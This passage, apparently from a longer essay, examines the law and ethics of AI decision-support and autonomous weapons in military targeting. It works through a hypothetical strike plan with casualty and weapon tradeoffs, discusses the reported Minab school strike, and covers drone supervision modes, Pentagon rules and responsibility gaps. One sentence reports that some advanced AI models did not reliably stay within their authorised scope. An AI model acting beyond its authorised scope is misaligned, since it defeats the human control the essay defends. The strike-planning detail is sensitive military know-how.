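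A machine can supply much of the evidence. It can find a vehicle in hours of video, match a radio signal to a known type of transmitter, or list everyone a suspect has phoned. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) explains that some systems use a person's contacts to predict whether they belong to an armed group and how senior they are. But a fighter's doctor, landlord or brother may have the same contacts as another fighter.

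Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, point out that image recognition software can only assign an object to categories in its digital library. If the library contains "building" but not "school", the software will label a school "building", which is correct but omits the fact that matters most legally.

The officer has to judge what the evidence means in law, which usually depends on what a person is doing or how people are using a place now. A soldier who has surrendered looks much like one who hasn't, and a barracks that has become a school may still have the same walls and roof.

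### Proportionality

Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test depends on what was expected before the attack, so civilian deaths that nobody could have expected do not by themselves make it unlawful. An attack that was expected to cause excessive harm is still unlawful if by luck it kills nobody.

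Software can estimate how far a blast will reach, how many people are likely to be in a building at a given hour, and how the result would change with a smaller bomb. The officer has to judge how much the target matters and whether the harm is excessive. The law gives no formula for weighing one against the other. Five civilian deaths would probably be excessive if the target were a lone sentry post, but perhaps not if it were a battery shelling a crowded town.

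Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, warns that over-reliance on computational models may displace this kind of judgement and make civilian harm seem normal. The article discusses the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs a more senior officer's approval. This number determines only who may approve the strike. But if the cut-off is five and the software estimates four deaths, hurried staff may conclude that the strike is lawful, even though four deaths could easily be excessive for a minor target.

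Officers would not necessarily do better without estimates, because their private guesses can be as wrong as a model's and nobody can inspect them afterwards. The staff should treat the estimate as evidence about one side of the comparison, and write down separately what they expect to gain.

### Precautions

Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians and gives a list of duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must:

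- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective
- choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it
- refrain from an attack that would cause excessive harm
- cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, has special protection, or would involve excessive harm
- warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit it
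- where several targets offer a similar advantage, choose the one that endangers civilians least.

"Feasible" is usually taken to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time, taking into account humanitarian and military considerations. A platoon under fire can do much less than a staff planning a strike for next week.

AI systems could probably help civilians most by searching for newer images, comparing weapons and watching a street for new arrivals. In *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* (Air & Space Forces Magazine), Palantir, which makes Maven Smart System, describes a tool that searches unstructured data for signs of civilians near a target. This vendor's account of what the tool can do doesn't show that it has prevented any deaths. An officer still has to decide how much checking is enough and whether to wait for more.

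The list applies to staff officers who plan an attack as well as to the commander who approves it. A strike goes through a *targeting cycle*, in which the commander sets objectives, the staff find and rank targets and match weapons to them, the commander approves some, crews carry out the strikes, and the staff assess the results. Including the staff matters because software can contribute at almost every stage. By the time the commander decides, it may have influenced which targets the staff propose, which weapon they recommend and how many deaths they expect.

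Dorsey and Bo say in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that lawyers have concentrated on autonomous weapons and given comparatively little attention to decision-support systems. They reject the common view that these systems raise few legal problems because they only assist people.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes this body of law, holds that people must make the legal judgements themselves, and that a decision-support system should help them without replacing or hindering them. It accepts that such systems could help protect civilians, for example by collecting more information about them. The Israeli military says that only a commander can make the final decision to use force, after legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers have reviewed the proposed targets.

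These positions are compatible, but the Israeli one covers only who decides. Whether the decision satisfied Article 57 also depends on what that commander and the staff did to verify the target, and how much they understood about the system that proposed it.

### The reasonable commander

A commander can make a mistaken judgement without breaking the law. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried General Lothar Rendulic, whose retreating troops had devastated northern Norway to slow a Soviet pursuit that never came. The tribunal acquitted him on that charge because he could honestly have believed, on the information he had, that the destruction was necessary.

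Later tribunals required more than an honest judgement from the attacker. In the 2003 Galić case, on the siege of Sarajevo, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected from the attack. Lawyers call this the *reasonable-commander standard*.

A machine's output is part of the information available, so a commander needs a reason either to follow it or to ignore it. Armed forces have not said what counts as a good reason. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, asks what standard applies when AI has written the recommendation and the whole process takes less than 90 seconds, and finds no answer in published Australian doctrine. American targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without publishing it,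 makes commanders responsible for complying with the law of war whatever tool they use. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, the doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

The existing standard can settle some of the easier cases. It would be unreasonable to follow a system when the officer knows that its data are old, when nobody has tested it in similar conditions, or when a drone shows something different. Skipping a five-minute check when there is an hour to spare would also be unreasonable. If the officer has made the checks time allows and nothing contradicts the system, following it is probably reasonable, even if the system turns out to be wrong.

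The legal problems raised by ignoring a system depend on its output. An officer who declines to strike a target the system proposes may have made a military mistake but has rarely broken the law, because armies have no legal duty to attack every lawful target. An officer who strikes without looking into a warning that children may be in the building has probably failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. Officers should therefore need less evidence to stop a strike after a warning about civilians than to start one on a system's proposal. The presumption in Article 52 supports this for schools and houses.

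Harder cases arise when the officer has no time to check the target. Suppose a system has been right about 98 of the last 100 rocket launchers. It now identifies another, which would fire in three minutes, and the officer has a vague feeling that something is wrong. One lawyer might say that a reasonable commander would trust the system's record over the feeling, while another might say that a commander who cannot explain a target has not verified it. No court has ruled on such a case. The answer probably also depends on who is near the launcher, because a mistaken strike on an empty field would do far less harm than one on a street of houses.

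The standard also relies on other commanders being able to say what was reasonable. Roff (2022) argues that training must cover the circumstances and environments in which officers may use a system and the risks involved, as well as how to operate it. She wants this training to be common enough for a commander's peers to assess what the commander did. Without it, a court might hear only that everyone in the headquarters accepted high scores without checking, which would be a defence if common practice defined what was reasonable.

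### A building with a score of 0.9

Suppose a division is fighting for a town. Its decision-support system proposes a three-storey building as an enemy headquarters, with a confidence score of 0.9. The headquarters is directing attacks on the division's supply route, and the commander wants a recommendation by this afternoon.

**What does the score measure?** The staff's technician explains that the software compares radio traffic with the traffic of known headquarters. In tests, 90 per cent of the sources with this score were headquarters. The score does not account for civilians, and it could be misleading in a town where real headquarters are much rarer than they were in the tests. It also applies only to the source of the signals, which the equipment can locate to within about 50 metres. Three buildings stand within that radius, and the software has picked the largest.

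**How old are the data?** The intercepts are nine days old, and headquarters move to avoid attack. If one in ten leaves its building each day, the chance that this one is still there after nine days is 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent. If the original score of 0.9 was right, the chance that a headquarters was there and has stayed is 0.9 × 0.39, or about 35 per cent. The screen still shows 0.9 because the software ignores the date of the intercepts.

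A reasonable commander could not approve a strike on a building that is probably not a headquarters and is in a street of homes. The officer therefore asks for a drone, which shows new cables running into the proposed building, guards on the door and several military vehicles arriving. This evidence is recent, does not depend on the radio traffic, and identifies one of the three buildings. If the drone had shown only closed shutters, the officer should have advised against the strike.

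**Who else is there?** The system recommends dropping a large bomb at 3 a.m. and estimates that two civilians will die. It counts the ground-floor shop on its map as empty at night, but the shop is a bakery where people start work at three. Families who fled the fighting are also sleeping next door, and the system's pre-war population figures do not include them. The staff raise the estimate to eight deaths.

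**Is there a less harmful option?** The bakery is closed by 10 p.m., so the staff compare a strike at that time with the one the system proposed. They also consider using a smaller missile aimed at the top floor.

| Option | Expected civilian deaths | Chance of disabling the headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Large bomb at 3 a.m. | 8 | 95% |
| Large bomb at 10 p.m. | 4 | 95% |
| Small missile at 10 p.m. | 1 | 80% |
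| Small missile at 10 p.m., with a second if the first fails | 1.2 | 96% |

Moving the large-bomb strike to 10 p.m. halves the expected deaths without reducing the military advantage, so Article 57 rules out the system's proposal. Choosing between the bomb and a single small missile is harder, because the missile is more likely to fail. But a second missile, fired only if the first failed, would raise the chance of success to 96 per cent (1 − 0.2 × 0.2). It would add only 0.2 expected deaths, since the crew would need it one time in five. If the division has the missiles, and can fire the second before the enemy leaves or rescuers arrive, the large bomb is very hard to justify.

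The officer still has to judge proportionality. If a strike is expected to kill about one civilian, that harm is unlikely to be excessive when the target is a headquarters directing attacks on the supply route. It might be excessive if the headquarters had already lost contact with its units.

Before 10 p.m., the staff write down what would require cancelling the strike: the vehicles and guards leave, an ambulance unit moves in, or people gather in the street for shelter. They also name the person watching the building and give that person a direct line to the crew. The duty to cancel applies as soon as such a change becomes apparent, so nobody should wait for the system to update its score.

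### When to call the legal adviser

Article 82 of the Protocol requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary. In the headquarters case, the officer should call one when the drone's pictures arrive, before the staff settle on a weapon. An adviser who first hears about the building at 9.45 p.m. can do little except approve or stop the strike.

Some targets always justify a call to the legal adviser, including schools, hospitals, religious buildings, homes, and objects that both soldiers and civilians use, such as power stations. The officer should also call when sources conflict, when the estimate of civilian harm rises, or when a system's score is the main evidence. A staff that processes hundreds of targets needs an adviser even earlier, when it sets the confidence level at which the system will propose a building as a target. That choice affects every later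 strike, but officers can easily mistake it for a technical setting.

The adviser doesn't need to know how to build a neural network, but does need to know:

- what the score measures, and in what conditions someone tested it
- which sources the system uses, and the date of the newest and oldest
- what kinds of civilian harm its estimates leave out
- whether the software has changed since its last legal review
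- what it will warn about, and what it will never warn about.

The last item is easy to forget because a screen that shows no schools looks the same whether the software searched for them and found none or never searched. The Israeli arrangement, in which engineers and lawyers review targets in the same room, should make such questions easier to ask, if there is time to answer them. However, the adviser only gives advice, and the commander remains responsible for the decision.

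### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in the south. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian authorities have given death tolls between 168 and 180.

Within days, American investigators thought that US forces were probably responsible, as Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then announced a formal inquiry led by a general from outside US Central Command, the headquarters that ran the campaign (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). The Pentagon has not published the inquiry's findings. In October, The Straits Times reported that senior officials intended to withhold the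 report until after the midterm elections at the earliest (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). Most of what is known about the causes therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

The fullest account appeared in September, in a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base, and American records still classified it as a Guard facility. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls and new entrances separated it from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. An American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database used by targeting staff.

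Before the war, staff entered the site into Maven Smart System under its old classification, along with other possible targets, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalise targets. Using Maven, staff did much of the work on target lists in minutes instead of hours. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no team of that kind reviewed the site. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

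#### Whether AI played a part

Early commentary, including Marijan's, attributed the strike to outdated intelligence rather than AI. Later reporting supports the claim about outdated intelligence but complicates the claim that AI was not the cause. People had recorded the wrong classification for the school years earlier, or failed to change it, and then gave it to the software. Nothing in the reporting suggests that an algorithm mistook the school for a base.

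But the officials also said some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The reporters could not establish why the staff expected this. If the account is right, these staff made an omission error. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, since software can work as designed while its users expect it to do something else.

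AI's share of the blame is still unclear because no public source shows whether Maven's algorithms moved the school up the target list or left its ranking unchanged, what the screen showed about the age of the data, or whether anyone looked at a recent image before approving the strike. AI probably contributed to the failure to catch the error, but no public official finding confirms this.

#### Whether the check was feasible

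The duty to verify depends on what was feasible, and here the check seems to have been easy. The building had been in the same place for years, commercial satellite images would have raised doubts, and the school had its own website. Checking each of 1,000 targets for fifteen minutes would take 250 hours, or one ten-hour day for 25 analysts.

The planners' best defence is that military considerations also count. They wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before Iran could respond, and a delay might have led to American deaths. But the American side chose the timetable, unlike a Patriot crew with an incoming track. The planners also did not have to delay the whole attack, because they could have removed from the first day's list any building that nobody had looked at recently.

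An independent fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council judged the strike more harshly. In September it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission concluded that the failure to verify went beyond negligence, because the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. It found no evidence of military use of the school. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* adds that the experts thought the school building was the intended point of impact, which would rule out a missile that was aimed at the base and missed. Their report is not legally binding, and the US State Department rejects it.

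According to the mission, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, whereas the anonymous officials describe a building with an outdated classification. Planners could have made both mistakes, but each calls for a different check. Analysts can confirm a building's use months in advance, but to confirm a commander's presence they need fresh evidence shortly before the strike, along with a new estimate of who else is there.

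Recklessness is also harder to prove against a person than against an organisation. The United States had the analyst's 2019 note, but the officer who approved the target may never have seen it. Under the reasonable-commander standard, that officer's guilt would depend on the information available to them and whether they used it reasonably. The United States could still have breached its duty to verify, even if the officer was not guilty. Lawyers also disagree about whether recklessness is enough for this war crime or whether a prosecutor must prove intent.

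Some of the public argument over Minab had little bearing on the law. A journalist told Fox News that the school served the children of Revolutionary Guard sailors, and described this as using civilians as shields. Sailors' children are civilians, and under Article 51 one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians, including the duty to take precautions. Those duties would apply even if Iran had deliberately put the school beside the base.

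Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some. Targeting experts have also suggested automatic comparison with public sources such as Google Maps, which would give staff evidence from outside the military's own records. Such checks could well prevent another Minab, but they also give officers more reason to expect an alert when something is wrong. Officers will need to know which errors the new function can detect and who looks for the others.

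## Delegating a task to a machine and answering for the result

Before the strike at Minab, staff approved a particular building as the target, however poorly they checked it. An officer who activates an autonomous weapon system approves something less specific, such as an attack on any enemy truck on a certain road before dawn. The weapon then selects the individual trucks, and the officer may not know which ones until it attacks them.

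### Approving an attack or stopping one

Suppose a battalion is guarding a river with six armed drones, whose software recognises the trucks the enemy uses to carry bridge sections. In approval mode, a drone that finds such a truck sends a picture to an operator and attacks only if the operator agrees. In monitoring mode, it sends the same picture and attacks after 20 seconds unless the operator stops it. Military writers describe the human as "in the loop" in approval mode and "on the loop" in monitoring mode.

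The operator sees the same picture either way, so the two modes can seem almost interchangeable. They differ most when the operator does nothing:

| Situation | Approval mode | Monitoring mode |
|---|---|---|
| The operator is distracted | No attack | The drone attacks |
| The operator is still unsure after 20 seconds | No attack yet | The drone attacks |
| The radio link fails | No attack | Depends on the drone's earlier instructions |
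| Several trucks appear at once | Some of them wait | The drones may attack them all |

Monitoring, in which the machine acts unless an officer stops it, makes sense when a delay would be more dangerous than a mistake, as when many missiles arrive together. In other cases, an inattentive officer may let the machine fire on a truck and harm the people inside, whereas the army would have missed a target if the machine had needed the officer's approval to fire.

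The difference between approval mode and monitoring mode grows with the operator's workload. Suppose the operator needs 15 seconds to judge a picture, and in a busy spell the drones send six a minute. The operator can judge only four of them. In approval mode the other two attacks wait, but in monitoring mode they go ahead without anyone having judged them.

Approval can also turn into monitoring without any change of mode. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that when a system sorts and ranks the information, the person in charge becomes a supervisor who questions less but keeps the formal authority to decide. They offer no data, but their argument is consistent with the case of the Israeli officer who was formally in the loop and described himself as a stamp of approval.

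### Why long watching dulls attention

A long line of research supports Hawley's pessimism about Patriot crews. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed contacts late in a watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step round a blank clock face for two hours and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice the usual distance. In his results, published in 1948, detection fell by 10 to 15 per cent within the first half hour and then declined more slowly.

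Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Some think continuous watching is hard work and wears people out, while others think it is so dull that the mind wanders.

Expectation also affects operators' judgement, even when they are alert. Suppose the drones choose a wrong target once in 500 attacks, and an operator notices something odd in a picture that is 20 times as likely to appear when the target is wrong. The chance that the target is wrong rises from 0.2 per cent to about 4 per cent. An operator who stopped every such attack would stop about 25 sound ones for each mistake. That might be well worth it on a road full of civilian lorries, but if a commander treats every stopped attack as a failure, operators will soon let these attacks go ahead.

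A person who only watches also loses track of the situation. Someone who has chosen targets for an hour knows what the traffic on the road normally looks like, but someone who has only watched may have to work this out after the warning appears, with 20 seconds left.

Shorter watches can help, and so can planted faults like those in the plant-simulator trial. It would still be unwise to let the safety of the road depend on how alert an operator is in the fourth hour. Limits the officer sets before activation keep working when the operator has stopped paying attention.

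### What to settle before activation

Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in 2026 that people need to be confident AI will deliver violence only where they intend it, AP reported. To have that confidence, they must first state their intent precisely enough for a machine to follow it.

The battalion wants to stop the enemy crossing the river, but the drones can only attack trucks that look like bridging trucks. They will go on attacking even if the enemy turns back, so somebody has to keep checking whether the enemy still intends to cross.

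**Area and duration.** The officer can estimate how many mistaken attacks to expect by multiplying the number of civilian lorries the drones will encounter by the software's error rate. Suppose the software mistakes one civilian lorry in 200 for a bridging truck. Between 2 a.m. and 5 a.m., under a curfew, two civilian lorries an hour use the road, so the drones encounter six and the expected number of mistaken attacks is 6 × 0.005 = 0.03. After 5 a.m. the traffic rises to 30 an hour. If the officer leaves the drones on until noon, they encounter another 210 lorries, and the expected number becomes 216 × 0.005 = 1.08. The officer's choice of hours has multiplied the expected number by 36, although the software's error rate is unchanged. Adding a second road to the area would also raise the expected number, because the drones would encounter more civilian lorries.

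American policy distinguishes a "specific target group", such as a formation of tanks that an operator has picked out, from a general class, such as every tank of one model. An operator who selects four trucks in a column and sends drones after them has chosen the targets, while an officer who permits attacks on any bridging truck has left that choice to the machine. The officer should also decide whether the drones may attack people, such as soldiers who get out of a truck and run.

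Some conditions for stopping are obvious, such as a ceasefire or friendly troops entering the area. An unexpected result is also a useful condition. If intelligence staff expected three bridging trucks and the drones have found ten, the enemy may have brought more, or the software may be mistaking something else for them. The officer could set the drones to pause after the third attack until someone has examined the results.

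If the drones lose communications, they could fly home, circle without attacking, or carry on within their limits. Stopping whenever the link fails would let the enemy defeat them by jamming it, but if they carry on, nobody can call them off for the ceasefire. Carrying on for ten minutes over an empty road at night is easier to defend than carrying on for three hours into the morning traffic.

The officer must also name who is supervising the machine and make sure that the next shift knows all of this. A relief who is told only that "the drones are up" does not know enough to take over supervision.

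Limits are safer when the machine is physically unable to break them. A drone with three hours of fuel cannot fly longer than that whatever its software does, but a written instruction to stop after three hours works only if the software follows it. In 2026, AI developers reported that some of their advanced models did not reliably stay within their authorised scope.

### The American rules and their missing update

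The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a revision of a directive first issued in 2012, requires designers to build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It permits autonomous weapons that pass the required reviews, so it is weaker than Annett and Giordano suggest when they read it as mandating human involvement in every operational engagement of an AI-based system. Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the West Point study who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy in 2023, said that year that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

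Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use in operations. The main exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment rather than people. A Patriot battery protecting an air base seems to qualify. The drones hunting trucks by the river would need the full review unless the deputy secretary waived it because of an urgent military need.

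If a weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or request further input from its operator. A drone that has lost its link cannot request input, so it would have to break off. The 2012 version also barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft from selecting new targets after losing communications. The 2023 version omits this ban, though a weapon built to select new targets would now count as autonomous and fall under the stricter rules.

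The armed services must certify that operators have learned enough about the system to exercise appropriate judgement and obey the law of war. They must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the system's limits in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. A commander who decides to activate drones until noon must therefore understand them, but the services have to certify only the operators.

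The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it probably leaves out much targeting software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that merges sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system, with its own doctrine and training. This sensibly bases the classification on what makes the targeting decision rather than on the hardware. If a program chooses a truck as the target and a pilot only flies to the coordinates, the pilot exercises little judgement about the target.

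On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). In late July, Tan (2026) still described the update as pending in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. There was no public sign of it by early December, though the Pentagon may have finished it without releasing it. Until a new text appears, the training duties of 2023 are the best public guide.

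The June memorandum orders a national security AI curriculum within 120 days, covering the limitations of AI systems as well as how to use them. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to take corrective action, a standard that a person on the loop could meet. Its statement that commanders remain accountable concerns civil liberties, privacy and unlawful surveillance rather than deaths in battle. Trump also wants no company to be able to disable a system that troops depend on. If companies lose that ability, a developer who discovered a dangerous fault could warn the military, but an officer would have to switch the system off.

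The Pentagon had approved its unpublished targeting doctrine two months before the memorandum. According to The Straits Times, a new chapter contrasts current systems, in which humans initiate actions, with future ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself (NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). The two statements can both be true, since the chapter's claims about AI initiating actions concern future systems, but the official did not say which decisions count as critical.

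Congress may settle some of this. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition. A Senate committee's draft would require systems to have fail-safes, keep records of how they selected targets, and let operators supervise them and intervene or end an attack. It would also ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. The defence bill had still not passed in mid-November, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain.

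Supervision after a system enters service already looks weak in places. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, and four said their requirements did not match the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, but the office that helps teach those principles had filled only three of its ten posts.

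*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for uncrewed forces to begin work by October 2027, and that it planned to give the military services direction on robotics careers in December 2026. The services may have to design careers in supervising autonomous weapons before anyone outside the Pentagon has seen the revised rules for those weapons.

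### The responsibility gap

Suppose one of the drones attacks a lorry full of furniture and kills the driver. The lorry looked like a bridging truck in the drone's image, the officer had set sensible limits, and the engineers had tested the software and disclosed its error rate. The officer and the engineers all contributed to the death, but it is hard to say who deserves blame.

Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that some weapons are impermissible because nobody can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths they cause. A just war, he wrote, requires that someone can bear responsibility for each death, because we owe this to the people we kill. He considered three candidates: the programmers, the commander and the machine. The programmers may have warned users of the risk, and the more the machine learns for itself, the less its behaviour is their doing. It becomes less fair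 to blame the commander as the machine takes over more of the choice. The machine cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compared the machine to a child soldier, who can act beyond an adult's control without being fully answerable.

Sparrow's argument is much stronger against a machine that roams a country choosing its own missions than against the drones by the river. The officer there chose the road and the hours and knew the error rate. An artillery commander answers for the decision to fire near a village even though nobody can predict where each shell will land, and the officer can answer for the drones in the same way. Sparrow anticipated this reply and thought it would fail once a machine was really choosing its own targets. It also fails for less autonomous machines if nobody has told the officer the error rate.

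Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), argue that the term "responsibility gap" covers four distinct problems. There may be nobody who deserves blame. The people involved may be unable to explain what happened to those it harmed. Officials may be unable to account for it to the public. And people may not know beforehand what they are supposed to do to prevent harm. Training bears most directly on the last problem, and good records help with the explanations, but neither can identify someone to blame when nobody deserves it.

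They recommend designing the whole arrangement of people and machines for "meaningful human control". In the version they draw on, the system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people using it, and at least one person must understand both what it can do and their own responsibility for it. The drones fall short of the first condition if they cannot respond to a ceasefire, however well the officer understands them.

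### Whether the commander should bear it

Kuennen places responsibility on officers in command, distinguishes the duty that comes with the office from actually feeling responsible, and wants training to develop both. An officer who knows in advance that they will answer for the result has a reason to ask about the error rate before launching the drones. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a sufficiently senior person could close the responsibility gap by voluntarily accepting responsibility for a machine's actions beforehand.

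A person can accept blame without deserving it. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the human operator who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The Patriot officer whom an Army board recommended reprimanding may be an example. If armies blame whoever was on duty, the people who bought the system and set its mode have less reason to fix anything.

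Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate answering for a result from deserving punishment for it. It can be fair to make a commander explain the furniture lorry to an inquiry, stop the drones, and see that the driver's family receives help, even if the commander did everything right. Punishment should depend on what the commander knew and could change. A commander would deserve it for leaving the drones on until noon without asking about traffic, but not for an error that no reasonable check could have found. The general who demanded monitoring mode and the official who approved the purchase should answer for those decisions too.

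### Command responsibility in law

The legal doctrine of command responsibility does not make a commander answer for everything. In 1945 an American military commission convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita over atrocities by troops in the Philippines, although his lawyers argued that he had lost contact with the troops. Critics have said ever since that he was executed for crimes he neither ordered nor could have stopped.

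Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, military commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if the commanders knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. In 2018 the court's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how little he could do about troops in another country. The United States has not joined the court but accepts the general doctrine of command responsibility.

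The doctrine of command responsibility is hard to apply to machines because it depends on a crime by a subordinate. A drone cannot intend anything, so it cannot commit a war crime. If the operator did nothing criminal either, there may be no crime for which the commander could be liable as a superior. A prosecutor would then have to show that the commander's own decision was criminal, for example that the commander released the drones knowing they would hit civilians. Careless supervision that is not a war crime may still break military law, as with negligent dereliction of duty, which American forces can prosecute. The state also remains responsible for violations by its armed forces, even if no individual is guilty.

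A commander who reads the report of a first mistaken attack and then relaunches the same drones over the same road can no longer use ignorance as a defence. A commander who arranges not to receive reports should not escape responsibility either, because the law also covers what a commander should have known.

### The moral buffer

An officer can formally accept these duties and still not feel that they caused the driver's death. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, gave one explanation in *Creating Moral Buffers in Weapon Control Interface Design* (2004). A *moral buffer*, in her account, is a layer of technology that lets people distance themselves from the harm they cause. The distance is partly physical, because the operator sees symbols on a screen. It also comes from treating the choice as the computer's. The wish to share blame with a machine, which Dobos and colleagues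 describe, belongs to this second kind.

Cummings drew on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. When that person was in another room, 65 per cent of volunteers gave the maximum shock, compared with 30 per cent when they had to press the person's hand onto a plate. The experiments tested distance from a victim rather than the use of software, so they support only part of her argument. Some drone crews have suffered badly after watching people for weeks and then killing them, which suggests that a camera can reduce emotional distance as well as create it.

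In monitoring mode, the operator may not even have looked at the lorry before the drone hit it. Annett and Giordano add that armies may then judge the effects through the same data systems that guided the attack, so that people infer the outcome instead of seeing it. If the software counts the lorry as a destroyed bridging truck, the officer will be told that the strike succeeded.

An officer who activates a system should have to check some of its results afterwards against evidence from another source. A patrol's photograph of broken furniture on the road, for example, would correct the record and show the officer more directly what happened. Commanders should keep these checks from becoming a punishment, or officers will learn to avoid them.

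### Refusing, stopping, objecting and reporting

Delegating responsibly depends largely on being willing to say no and knowing when to. An exercise can place an officer in a wet valley full of farm lorries, with drones that their makers tested in a desert and a colonel who wants them launched by midnight. The officer might decline to launch them, launch them over a smaller area, or insist on approval mode. Instructors should mark the officer's reasons, because in some versions refusing will let the enemy cross and kill people downstream. Similarly, the Pentagon's directive does not treat never engaging a target as the way to minimise failures.

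Stopping a system should need less authority than starting it. In American military flying exercises, any participant can call "knock it off", and everyone stops. A private watching the drones should have the same power, and an officer should decide whether to restart. For a system defending a ship against missiles, a needless stop could be fatal, so its crew need narrower conditions for stopping it and much more practice. Trainers should also time how long trainees take to recognise a mistake and stop the system. If a drone attacks after 20 seconds and most trainees need 25, the commander should not use monitoring mode with that delay, however conscientious the crew.

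Objecting to an order is difficult because American military law presumes that orders are lawful, and a person who disobeys one risks punishment if a court disagrees. Suppose a colonel orders the staff to treat every target the system scores above 0.9 as confirmed. An order to use a fallible system is usually lawful. The officer should explain what could go wrong, give the evidence, offer an alternative and ask for the legal adviser, and may ask for the order in writing. A permanent role for challenging decisions makes this less of a personal confrontation. If the colonel insists, the officer will normally have to comply with the general order. But if the system then marks a building that the officer knows is a school in use, with no sign of military activity, an order to attack it would be clearly unlawful and the officer must refuse.

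Officers are unlikely to report errors if their reports are mainly used to convict them. American civil aviation partly addressed this problem in 1976 with a confidential reporting system run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The Senate committee's draft includes a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in military AI. The repository would help only if its entries reached the people who needed them, unlike the Patriot test results and the analyst's note about the Minab school.

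### The view that no training is enough

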